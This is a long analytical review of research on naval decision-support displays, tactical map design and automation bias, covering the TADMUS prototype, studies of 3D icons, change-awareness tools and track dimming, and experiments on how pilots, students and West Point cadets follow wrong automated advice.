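The second list was a late addition. In Rummel's study, seven captains and nine tactical action officers saw a window that set out rival hypotheses side by side but gave only supporting evidence and assumptions. Its designers reasoned that a fact against one hypothesis would either rule it out or appear as support for another. An officer who looked only at the "attack" column would have had to notice for himself that something was missing. One of the captains preferred a screen without the window.

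The designers wanted the module to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe facts that support what one already thinks. Hutchins and colleagues cite a study in which Navy personnel with air-defence experience showed this bias in their normal work. In another, Army intelligence analysts showed less of it when a display made clear how uncertain the positions of enemy units were. Listing the assumptions could also help the captain see what to check. If the case for a threat depends on assuming that the aircraft carries a weapon, the captain may be able to send a friendly aircraft to look.

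The prototype labelled tracks as threats or non-threats and ranked them by urgency, although Morrison and colleagues write that it should support decisions without automating them and should not filter or extensively process the data. The basis for assessment set out the data behind the program's label. An officer could also open the opposite hypothesis and see the case for it in the same form, which a simple alarm would not allow. Hutchins and colleagues call this a status display, which shows the state of affairs and the reasons for an action, as opposed to a command display, which gives only an instruction. Officers in Rummel's study had said they wanted the raw data before deciding to engage.

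### Eight teams with and without the prototype

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight experienced teams, focusing on the captain and the tactical action officer. After training and two practice runs, each team went through four scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype as well, for 32 runs in all. The experimenters varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many contacts, some highly ambiguous, and little time.

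The experimenters stopped the officers at set times to ask which tracks were of greatest interest, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Other experts judged whether the teams had warned, illuminated and defended against threatening tracks when the rules of engagement called for it. Illuminating an aircraft means pointing a fire-control radar at it, which its pilot may take as a threat. The experimenters also counted and classified the teams' voice messages.

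| Measure | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts named, early and in mid-scenario | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts named, late in the scenario | About the same |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | Significantly more likely |
| Warnings and illumination | No difference |
| Messages passing on sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of messages about critical contacts | Slightly higher, not significant |
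| Mistaken engagements | No count reported |

Naming the critical contacts sooner gives a team more time and more choices, and defensive measures were what officers in the baseline study had most often neglected. These are real gains, and they came from experienced officers, not students. But Morrison and colleagues report what share of the critical contacts the officers named, not how many unimportant ones they named as well. The prototype also displayed a priority list, so a team could have improved its score by reading the list aloud. That might still be useful in a fight, but it is weaker evidence that the officers understood the situation better.

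The result for warnings is harder to interpret. Morrison and colleagues had predicted that teams with a better grasp of the situation would take provocative steps later. They found no difference in the number of tracks that teams warned or illuminated. Several of their experts then argued that warnings were a poor measure in these scenarios, since a captain who is confident that a track is harmless may rightly leave it alone. That may be true, but by this reasoning a drop in warnings would have counted as a success even though the lack of one did not count as a failure.

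The experiment also did not measure whether the prototype prevents mistaken attacks. Officers rated the basis for assessment highly as a way to avoid engaging friendly or neutral aircraft, and Morrison and colleagues write as though it reduces that risk, but the evidence is the officers' opinion. An experiment this small could hardly have settled the question. At the baseline rate of two wrong engagements in 24 runs, we would expect one or two in the 16 runs without the prototype, so having none in the 16 runs with it could easily be luck.

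Teams talked less with the prototype, mainly because they had less need to ask for and pass on sensor data. The captain and the tactical action officer exchanged about 40 per cent of the messages with or without the prototype. About a fifth of all messages were clarifications, and the prototype made no difference to that category as a whole. This doesn't quite support the abstract of Morrison and colleagues' paper, which reports significantly fewer messages "to clarify the tactical situation". Teams asked fewer questions about speed, altitude, IFF and radar signals, but slightly more about which track an order referred to. Morrison and colleagues attribute the extra questions to officers becoming more precise about track numbers, which made vague orders stand out.

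Hutchins and colleagues describe a captain who heard his tactical action officer order a warning, glanced at the track history and saw the reason for himself. This saved time, but it also meant that neither officer had to state the reason aloud, where someone else might have corrected it. Sending fewer messages is a benefit only if the missing ones would not have helped the crew catch mistakes.

The officers liked the prototype. They rated it an average of 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.16 out of 5 for usability, with lower marks for the modules that were mostly text. How much they used it is less certain. Experts who noted every minute where the captain and the tactical action officer were directing their attention recorded the prototype in 66 per cent of their observations. Morrison, Marshall and colleagues (1997), in *Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments*, later fitted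 seven officers with eye trackers in two scenarios and found that they looked at the prototype less than a third of the time. They looked at it about five and a half times a minute, for an average of no more than three seconds each time. The eye-tracking data were preliminary, and electrical interference spoiled some of them, but they are a more direct measure than an observer's impression. In both studies captains used the prototype more than tactical action officers, who had to manage many tracks at once and relied more on the map.

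The evaluation compared the whole prototype with no prototype, so it does not show which modules produced the gains. The same eye-tracking paper gives three reasons for not removing modules one at a time: each would have needed a substitute with comparable information, the modules worked as a set, and experts are good at compensating for a poor display. These objections are reasonable, but the central idea, the lists of evidence for and against, was not tested separately.

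More seriously for the study of reliance, the design had no condition in which the program's assessment was deliberately wrong. The simulator fed its data straight into the prototype, whereas on a ship the data would come from sensors, with their errors and gaps. The 1996 results therefore do not show whether the lists would have helped officers to notice the error, or the label and high ranking would have persuaded them, if the program had labelled an airliner as a threat.

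### The second prototype and the 1998 usability study

The group revised the display in response to the officers' comments. The second prototype used two touch screens and included its own map, which was flat by default with an optional three-dimensional view. Later Navy experiments examined this choice. Officers had complained that selecting a track on the map did not select it on the prototype, and the new version linked the two selections. An arrow beside the altitude showed whether the track was climbing, descending or level, much as Crowe had asked after the shootdown. Alerts now showed their age in minutes instead of the clock time. The officers had also asked to be able to overrule the program's threat assessments and priorities, which suggests that they had not always agreed with the program.

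Schmorrow (1998), in *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, tested how easily people could operate the new version. He gave participants small tasks, such as finding track 7012 on the map or working out whether track 7013 was close enough to launch its weapons. His three targets were that participants would complete 90 per cent of the tasks, rate the display at least "somewhat easy" to use and be at least "somewhat satisfied" with it. The prototype missed the first two and met the third. All the participants said they had enjoyed working with it and that it would be a significant step forward.

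Someone can thus like a display and expect it to improve the Navy's work, yet still fail to get an answer from it, so there is reason to treat the high ratings from 1996 with caution too. Schmorrow deliberately left decision making out of his study. His closing questionnaire covered the toolbar, the map, the quick-access track buttons, the track profile, the response manager and the track summary, so it produced no ratings of the basis for assessment either.

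Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998), in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, repeated the 1996 findings and added that significant work remained on designing such systems and training people to use them. The programme's last experiment combined the two branches. In a 1999 progress report, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to compare eight six-person teams using ordinary simulator displays with eight that had the prototype and about five and a half hours of training. The participants were experienced officers on a course for future department heads. Any difference between the two groups could have come from the display, the training or both. Five other teams had used the display without the training in 1998, but mainly to help the researchers refine their procedure.

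In September 1998, Schmorrow described the display as a prototype still in development, with a formal test aboard a Navy ship planned for 1999. Johnston and colleagues were still running it in 1998 as a stand-alone system that did not exchange data with the simulator beside it.

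## Experiments on the tactical map: realism, clutter and missed changes

The second TADMUS prototype included an optional three-dimensional map, which seemed to solve a problem on the *Vincennes*, whose large screens could not show altitude. In the early 2000s Harvey Smallman, Mark St. John and colleagues at Pacific Science & Engineering Group, a San Diego company, ran studies for the Navy on how such a map should look. In several of them, people preferred or trusted a display that made them perform worse.

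### Realistic icons and three-dimensional views

A conventional naval map marks each track with an abstract symbol whose colour and outline show its identity. A three-dimensional display draws the same area in perspective and often replaces the symbols with icons, which are small realistic models of ships and aircraft. Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, recall that Navy users often praised these icons. Users rated them above symbols and expected to do better with them, but in tests of naming, memorising and searching, people consistently identified the comparable military symbols better.

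Real aircraft look alike, and so do small pictures of them, whereas designers make military symbols different. An icon's shape also has to show several things at once. In one illustration, two aircraft icons seem to point the same way, but one represents level flight towards the south-east and the other a descent towards the east. An officer who needs to know whether an aircraft is diving could easily misread that picture.

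Perspective also distorts distance. In a picture of a flat sea, a patch one mile square appears half as wide at 40 miles as at 20, but only about a quarter as deep. According to Smallman and St. John, people assume that depth shrinks at the same rate as width, so they would take the far patch to be about half a mile deep. A large sample of psychology students made this mistake in 71 per cent of their line drawings. Few people notice it in daily life because it is negligible within arm's reach.

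Smallman and St. John call misplaced faith in realistic displays "naive realism." Because seeing feels effortless, accurate and complete, they argue, people expect a realistic display to be just as easy to take in. But the brain samples only a little of any scene and fills in the rest with assumptions, without people noticing. Users may also have better reasons for wanting realism. Smallman and St. John accept that some may fear a designer will leave out information they need, and the officers in Rummel's study who wanted raw data before an engagement may have had the same worry.

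*Promoting Rapid Situation Awareness in Tactical Displays* describes a test of supporters' claim that three-dimensional displays let an officer understand a situation at a glance. Three groups of 13 people watched a nine-minute air-defence scenario, which the experimenters stopped every 30 seconds to ask about four randomly chosen tracks. One group had a three-dimensional view with icons, another a flat map with icons and the third a flat map with symbols. The three-dimensional group's awareness score was at first a third of that of the group with flat symbols, and it took four minutes to catch up, in which time an aircraft at 450 knots would fly 30 nautical miles.

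The three-dimensional view did better on the attributes that its icons made visible but the flat maps left in pop-up text. Flat icons also showed heading better than flat symbols did. Making a fact visible may therefore matter more than adding a third dimension.

Winters, Hildebrand and colleagues, in *Building Situation Awareness*, reached a similar conclusion in a separate test at Dahlgren, Virginia. The 45 participants, most of them on active duty in the Navy, searched a map of about 300 tracks and reference points for tracks that met set conditions, such as airliners over water below 25,000 feet. The experimenters expected the three-dimensional display to help most with this task, because it drew a line from each aircraft down to the surface and exaggerated height tenfold. It gave no benefit, and its icons were harder to search than flat symbols.

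Putting more information inside a symbol improved response times by 40 to 60 per cent in two of the tasks. The newer military symbols, for instance, marked a tanker with the letters OT, so participants could find one without opening the text for every ship. The tracks did not move, and participants could not zoom or change their viewpoint. These limits probably hurt performance with the three-dimensional display most.

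Smallman and St. John suggest drawing aircraft icons as caricatures, which keep the features that help people recognise an aircraft and remove the rest. They report that such icons did very well on both performance and preference. Their results also give reason for caution about augmented-reality headsets and three-dimensional pictures on large tables, because officers will probably like them whether or not they improve decisions.

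### Changes missed after an interruption

Naive realism applies to time as well as space, because a continuously updated map seems certain to reveal any change. The map displays only the present, though, so an officer who turns away to answer a radio call has to remember what it looked like before to notice what changed.

Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, summarise two experiments on this problem. In the earlier one, undergraduates watched 13 or 40 aircraft for threatening changes in attributes such as course, speed and radar emissions, stopping from time to time for a minute of mental arithmetic. Those who had only a map comparable to the Navy's displays correctly identified 34 per cent of the critical changes. They had also been overconfident, and their confidence ratings fell by 26 per cent after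 the task.

Other participants had software that detected the changes and listed them beside the map. The list improved performance, but adding red circles around the changed aircraft did not improve it further. The best version, CHEX (Change History EXplicit), linked the list to the map, so that selecting an entry highlighted the aircraft. With 40 aircraft on the screen, participants using CHEX identified changes 80 per cent faster than those with the map alone and 40 per cent faster than those with the circles. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) gives somewhat different figures for the same experiment, with an error rate of 60 per cent for the map alone and 29 per cent more time for the circles, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain.

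The later experiment compared the list with instant replay, which many users and some human-factors specialists expected to work well. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) tested five displays with 35 people, about seven per display, recruited from a classified-advertising website, local universities and the researchers' own company. Each person monitored about 50 aircraft through three 15-minute scenarios, which averaged 36 significant changes each. The screen went blank five times per scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

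| Display | What it added to the map | Changes reported | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map alone | Nothing | 60% | Intermediate |
| Replay | Playback from the last interruption at 20 times normal speed | 60% | Intermediate |
| Replay with markers | Red triangles on changed aircraft, during playback only | Almost 80% | Intermediate |
| Lasting markers | Red triangles until the participant reported the change | More than with either replay | Most |
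| CHEX | A list of changes linked to the map | 100% | Fewest |

Participants using the map alone missed up to 48 per cent of changes during interruptions and 30 per cent of changes that happened while they were watching, so interruptions explain only part of the problem. The lasting markers led to many false reports because they showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so participants guessed.

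Once the analysts separated easy changes from hard ones, participants with the basic replay were slower than those with the map alone. After an interruption, they took 32 seconds to report a change, against 23 seconds without it, because they spent time watching the playback and still had to spot the change themselves. They still used the replay 31 to 34 times per scenario, although there were only five interruptions to recover from.

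Participants with CHEX were 57 per cent faster than those with the map alone and missed no changes. However, CHEX had already listed every change they were asked to report, and none of the five conditions used an incomplete list. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a complete list, but not whether they would still find a change that the list omitted. At sea, someone has to decide which changes the list should include. St. John and Smallman propose simple "trip wires", such as an aircraft leaving an air lane or switching on its fire-control radar, and acknowledge the usual problems of trust and reliability. A watch officer who relies on such a list may look at the map less, which may give an attacker that triggers none of the trip wires a better chance of going unnoticed.

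St. John and Smallman draw four design principles from these studies. Software should detect changes, announce them unobtrusively, let the user sort them by importance, and put the details on the map only when the user asks. They found an exception to the last principle in a different task, supervising a mission, where people did better when new messages appeared on the map immediately and only old ones were hidden.

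### Dimming the less threatening tracks

Software can also make the map easier to read by dimming the tracks that matter least. St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005), in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, tested this with 27 experienced US Navy users in a realistic simulation of air defence. An algorithm continuously rated the threat from each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Dimming improved the timeliness of responses to threatening aircraft by 25 per cent, and it helped most with threats away from the centre of the display. Twenty-five of the 27 users also preferred the display with dimming.

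Dimming a symbol is a recommendation to ignore it, just as labelling it "not a threat" would be. It is harder to reject than a label because the officer never has to approve it. If a program wrongly highlights an airliner, the officer looks at it and may notice the mistake from its altitude or IFF reply. If the program wrongly dims an attacker, the officer has less reason to look, and nothing on the screen draws attention to the mistake. An officer who misses the attacker as a result commits an error of omission.

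Officers can best guard against wrongly dimmed aircraft by checking the algorithm's assessments. St John and colleagues report that their users appropriately distrusted these assessments and spot-checked them, and that dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged significantly threatening. This is reassuring, since people who followed the algorithm blindly would have changed their judgements to match it. But an overall result like this can hide how users judge the few aircraft that the algorithm gets wrong. Officers may also judge a dimmed aircraft correctly but too late.

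Suppose, for illustration, that a program dims 40 aircraft, one of them by mistake, and that the officer checks eight of the 40 at random each minute. The chance of missing that aircraft is 0.8 in any one minute and 0.8³, or about 0.51, over three minutes of an eight-minute approach. St. John and Smallman argue that even simple automation can free users to scan the rest of the display. Whether dimming makes a ship safer depends largely on whether officers use the time they gain to do that scanning.

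Dimming leaves the track on the screen, but software that filters the radar signal can discard an echo before it becomes a track. The US Navy's Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) describes a research project on radar clutter, meaning unwanted echoes such as those from clouds. The project's developers want radar operators to know why the software reached its decision. Such an explanation can help an operator reject a cloud that the software has called a threat, but it cannot help with a real aircraft that the software has discarded as a cloud unless the operator can see what the software discarded.

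### Showing threat ratings and uncertain positions

Liebhaber and Feher recommend that when an officer selects a track, a window should open beside it on the map with the program's threat rating for the aircraft, the rating's history and a full list of the evidence. The history would help officers notice changes they had missed. In Liebhaber and Feher's model, flying at 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating of an aircraft near a coast, and flying at 500 adds 1.8. If an aircraft sped up while an officer was interrupted, the officer could later see when its rating had jumped and look for the cause.

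Liebhaber and Feher advise against giving the threat rating as a number and suggest a graphic with the words high, medium and low instead. Air-defence officers told them that threat is a fuzzy concept, that a number suggests more precision than the judgement has, and that three levels are enough. Liebhaber and Feher also cite research in which graphics worked better than numbers for judging whether something was more or less threatening. But much of the support for their advice is what officers said they wanted, and the replay and icon experiments show that such preferences are an unreliable guide.

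A word such as "medium" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the program has high confidence that the aircraft is moderately dangerous, or that it cannot distinguish an airliner from an attacker. An officer would want to respond differently in each case, for example by seeking a visual identification in the second. The list of evidence may show which meaning applies, but only to an officer with time to read it.

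A contact's position can also look more certain than it is. A submarine's passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction and frequency of a sound, and the crew have to work out the source's range, course and speed. A slow ship nearby and a faster one farther away can produce the same series of directions. Designers therefore draw an area of uncertainty, the region where the contact probably is, which shrinks as more data arrive.

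Prouty (2007), in *Displaying Uncertainty*, tested displays of this kind with 30 submariners: ten commanding or executive officers, ten department heads and ten fire control technicians, the enlisted specialists who help work out a contact's position. Each group estimated a contact's range in four scenarios. There was no significant difference in accuracy between the groups, but with ten people in each, the study could have detected only a large difference.

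*The Impact of Uncertain Contact Location on Situation Awareness and Performance* reports an experiment in which greater uncertainty about contacts' locations increased university students' workload and moderately reduced their awareness and performance. It did not affect the awareness of expert submariners working in a real submarine combat system, or the accuracy of the tactical picture they compiled. Experts may already allow for uncertainty that novices handle badly. Prouty compared groups of people and this experiment compared levels of uncertainty, so neither shows whether drawing the area where a contact might be leads to better decisions than drawing a single point.

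## Automation bias in experiments, from cockpit simulators to West Point cadets

In the 1990s psychologists began to count errors of omission (missing what an aid fails to flag) and of commission (acting on its wrong advice). They started in aircraft cockpits, where computers had begun to monitor the engines and suggest what to do. A pilot there has much the same problem as a watch officer, whose instruments may contradict a machine's advice.

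### Pilots and students in simulated cockpits

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes one of the first tests of automation bias, which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1992. Pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters did so, although their instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist also shut down the wrong engine, so the automated advice does not account for all the errors.

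In 1999 Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published a comparison that covered both kinds of error. Students did a simulated flight task, some with an aid that monitored the gauges for them and some without. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the gauges were always right. Students without the aid noticed almost every event. Those with it missed roughly four in ten of the events it failed to announce, and they followed its recommendations about two times in three when the gauges contradicted them.

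In 1998 Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots who flew highly automated aircraft. The pilots made both omission and commission errors, including shutting down an engine on a false fire warning. When they explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember confirming signs that the simulator had never shown. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the experienced pilots in this study were more prone to omission errors than the inexperienced ones. Making some pilots formally accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this is a post hoc correlation, and such pilots may simply be more careful people.

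Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, summarise a 2001 experiment in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on the wings or the tail. Pilots with an automated aid made considerably more right decisions than pilots without one when its advice was correct, but did worse when it was wrong. They followed the wrong advice even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it.

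Mosier and Skitka explained such errors as a way of saving effort, since following a prompt takes less work than gathering and weighing evidence. Other researchers put more weight on excessive trust, the belief that the machine's judgment is better. The difference matters to designers, because a quicker way to check the advice will help someone who is saving effort but not someone who sees no reason to check. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group found in 2000 that believing in the superiority of computers was only weakly related to commission errors. In the group's earlier work, where the contradicting information was in plain view, the same belief had strongly predicted compliance. Perhaps belief matters most when checking is easy, and the wish to save effort matters most when checking is laborious.

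### What participants had looked at

An experimenter has to know what participants looked at to separate those who never checked an automated recommendation from those who checked and still followed it. Manzey and colleagues tracked this using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the log recorded which readings each person had opened.

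In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for most of a 4.5-hour session before the test. They had to find the cause of faults such as a leaking or blocked valve and order the right repair, while recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appeared. Three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and the aids differed in how much of the repair they took over. The fourth group had no aid. The experimenters told the students with aids that the diagnoses were highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check before ordering a repair.

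The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in the test and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The three aids did not differ significantly on this measure, although groups of 14 could have revealed only a large difference. Submarine track management, a naval task, gives a better test of how much to automate.

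The students with aids still did better overall. They diagnosed almost all of the other 18 faults correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for the manual group, so an average student made about 0.4 wrong diagnoses with an aid and 1.7 without. On a ship, the single failure would matter more than this total if that failure involved an airliner.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 7 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened every one, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because something looked odd, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the readings without taking in the numbers, an effect they call "looking-but-not-seeing".

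In a second experiment, with 88 students, they tested this suspicion directly. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six had left out part of the check. The other five had opened everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the flow of nitrogen had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one student followed the aid knowing that the evidence contradicted it, and he could give no clear reason.

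The three students who misremembered the nitrogen flow resemble the *Vincennes*'s tactical information coordinator, who, as the Navy's medical team understood it, reported the descent he expected while his console showed a climb. Three students are not many, but the log shows that they had opened the reading, whereas nobody could prove that the coordinator had looked at the one on his console.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows advice without consulting available evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of contrary evidence but defers to the machine. They compare the weak form to negligence. In the second experiment, six students fit the weak form and one fits the strong form. The four who looked at the contrary evidence without registering it fit neither well, because they made the check expected of a diligent operator.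 A rule that officers must open a track's readings before accepting its identity would catch people who skip the check but would do little for people like these four.

### Attention, experts and training

These results support the explanation that Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey had proposed in a 2010 review article. They attributed most automation bias to how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks shifts attention, deliberately or unconsciously, away from the one that a machine seems to be handling. Trust contributes because people watch a trusted machine less. If they are right, bias should grow when the workload is heavy, and when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only helping to analyse the situation.

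Divided attention cannot fully explain automation bias. A later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found the bias in people who had only one task, such as reading X-rays for signs of cancer or interpreting a heart trace. People with a single task can still be inattentive, so this evidence does not rule out inattention as a cause.

Parasuraman and Manzey also claimed that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Studies of experts agree that experience does not eliminate the bias, but they disagree on whether it reduces it. In Mosier's study, the more experienced pilots made more omission errors. In a 2023 study of radiologists, wrong advice from software reduced accuracy at every level of experience, but the less experienced readers followed it more often. People usually gain expertise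 in a task and long familiarity with a reliable machine over the same years, and the two may have opposite effects on the bias.

Manzey's own second experiment qualifies the claim about training. The aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the test. When it failed again later, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Watching the aid make a mistake was evidently more useful than the warning that all the students had received. Manzey and colleagues report the difference between the groups as statistically significant, but it rests on 11 errors in all and falls just short of the conventional threshold with the usual correction for small numbers.

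Other results from the same experiment fit the idea that one failure changes habits. Students who saw an early failure later checked 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent for the rest. Their reported trust fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they still checked nearly all the readings after it had recovered. A questionnaire at that point would have suggested that the effect of the failure had worn off. The test lasted about two hours, and nobody knows whether the habit would survive months of correct advice at sea.

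### One decision about one aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task and a far larger sample of 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults.

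In a typical round, a participant sees a picture of a partly obscured aircraft. The taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail distinguish the participant's own air force from the enemy's. The participant has 10 seconds, or 7 in some rounds, to choose "friendly" or "enemy". The participant then reads that an AI algorithm, or in other rounds a human analyst, has identified the aircraft as one or the other, and that this adviser either has undergone extensive testing and training on such aircraft or is still undergoing it. After a reminder of the first answer, the participant gives a final one. In about one round in nine, the participant gets no advice and the first answer stands.

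Participants began with five practice rounds, which had clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback, and then did ten rounds of the real task. The last five were harder because one of the three features was entirely hidden, so no participant could be sure of the answer. The computer decided at random whether the advice would be right, so it was wrong about half the time, no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Participants did not know this, and they got no feedback after the practice rounds that could have shown them.

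Horowitz and Kahn studied how reliance on AI changes with knowledge of it. They combined quiz answers, familiarity with the subject and experience of using AI into one index. They predicted a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand, so they expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid its advice, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it sensibly.

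The estimated chance that a participant would change an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. The curve has the predicted shape, but it shows how often people changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. The fall from 25 to 16 per cent may mean that knowledgeable people recognised bad advice, or only that they were stubborn. If changing fewer answers is a sign of aversion, the people who knew most about AI were more averse than those who knew least, contrary to the theory. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

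An appendix gives better evidence of participants' judgement. Horowitz and Kahn counted how many changed answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that went from wrong to right rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as knowledge of AI increased. Calibrated trust would produce this pattern, although the improvement was concentrated in this group.

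Most participants seem to have found the task very hard. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would average 2.5. Those who got none right later changed more than a quarter of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. People who are guessing can reasonably defer to an adviser. Calling this automation bias would stretch the term, which implies that the person had evidence against the advice and failed to use it.

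### The same task at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The director of a compulsory course in international relations invited 529 cadets by email, offering a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's marks, and 236 completed the survey. For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where a participant could have checked the advice against the picture.

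| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| People | 236 | 702 |
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which wrong AI advice changed the answer | 20 | 143 |
| These as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted estimate for rounds with wrong AI advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
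| Rounds counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The two pairs of percentages for wrong advice describe the same errors. The lower pair divides them by all the easier rounds in which an AI gave advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and nobody could make the error. Dividing by only half of those rounds gives 7.8 per cent for the cadets (20 errors in half of 516 rounds) and 18 per cent for the civilians (143 errors in half of 1,592). The higher pair in the table is almost the same. It comes from a statistical model that uses only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The higher pair is the better measure of how often an officer will follow the machine when it is wrong.

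On both measures, the cadets made the error less than half as often as the civilians. The difference is statistically solid, though the uncertainty range for the cadets' adjusted rate is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

### What the 45 per cent counts

The coding does not support what the last row of the table seems to show, that both groups were far more inclined to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Kahn and colleagues read the row that way, and add that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to take correct advice.

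Kahn and colleagues counted participants as following advice only if they changed their first answer to match it. They counted every other response to correct advice as algorithm aversion. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft as friendly, and kept that answer after the AI also identified it as friendly, would therefore be counted as averse to the algorithm despite agreeing with it.

Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, which would have excluded rounds in which the two agreed. But their table appears to include every easier round with AI advice, whatever the first answer was. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, 1,180 in total, and an AI gave advice in about 44 per cent of all rounds, which comes to about 520. The table has 516. If the advice was right in half of them, 229 "rejections" out of about 258 would mean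 that cadets turned down correct advice nearly nine times in ten. The civilians' figure is about the same. Agreement between the advice and the first answer explains such a rate far better than distrust does.

The 45 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about algorithm aversion, as is its comparison with the much lower rates of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

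If half the advice was right, we can estimate by subtraction from the same counts that correct advice led civilians to fix a mistake in about 80 rounds and cadets in about 30. Wrong advice led civilians to abandon a right answer in 143 rounds and cadets in 20. On balance, advice no better than a coin toss therefore harmed the civilians and slightly helped the cadets. This suggests that the cadets were better at telling good advice from bad, and not just more suspicious of all advice, like operator B in the invented signal detection example.

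Kahn and colleagues report two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Their summary statistics give 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, while their discussion gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. In both sets, cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as civilians.

### Whether military education made the difference

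Kahn and colleagues suggest, but acknowledge they cannot prove, that the cadets' education explains the result. West Point teaches all its students about military technology and the responsible use of AI, and the cadets scored higher than the civilians on every measure of AI knowledge and experience. The study's data also show that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, which is a simpler explanation.

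Cadets got 77 per cent right in the practice trials. Civilians got 52 per cent, barely above chance, and their scores were spread only slightly more widely than pure guessing would produce. Somebody who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has a reason to reject bad advice that a guesser lacks. The cadets' advantage remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, since a lucky guesser and a competent observer can both get four, so the adjustment removes only part of the effect of skill.

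In the model, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds after advice from an AI and in 6.1 per cent after advice from a human analyst. For civilians, the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference between AI and human advice was significant, so Kahn and colleagues may have measured a willingness among these young adults to take advice from anyone.

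They also see good calibration in how the cadets responded to the description of the adviser. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the message described an extensively tested adviser and in 4.6 per cent when it described one still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction. Paying attention to test results is a good habit for an officer, but in this experiment the adviser described as tested was wrong as often as the one described as still in testing. The cadets showed that they listened to a claim about reliability, not that their trust matched actual reliability. A supplier's exaggerated claim might have influenced them just as much.

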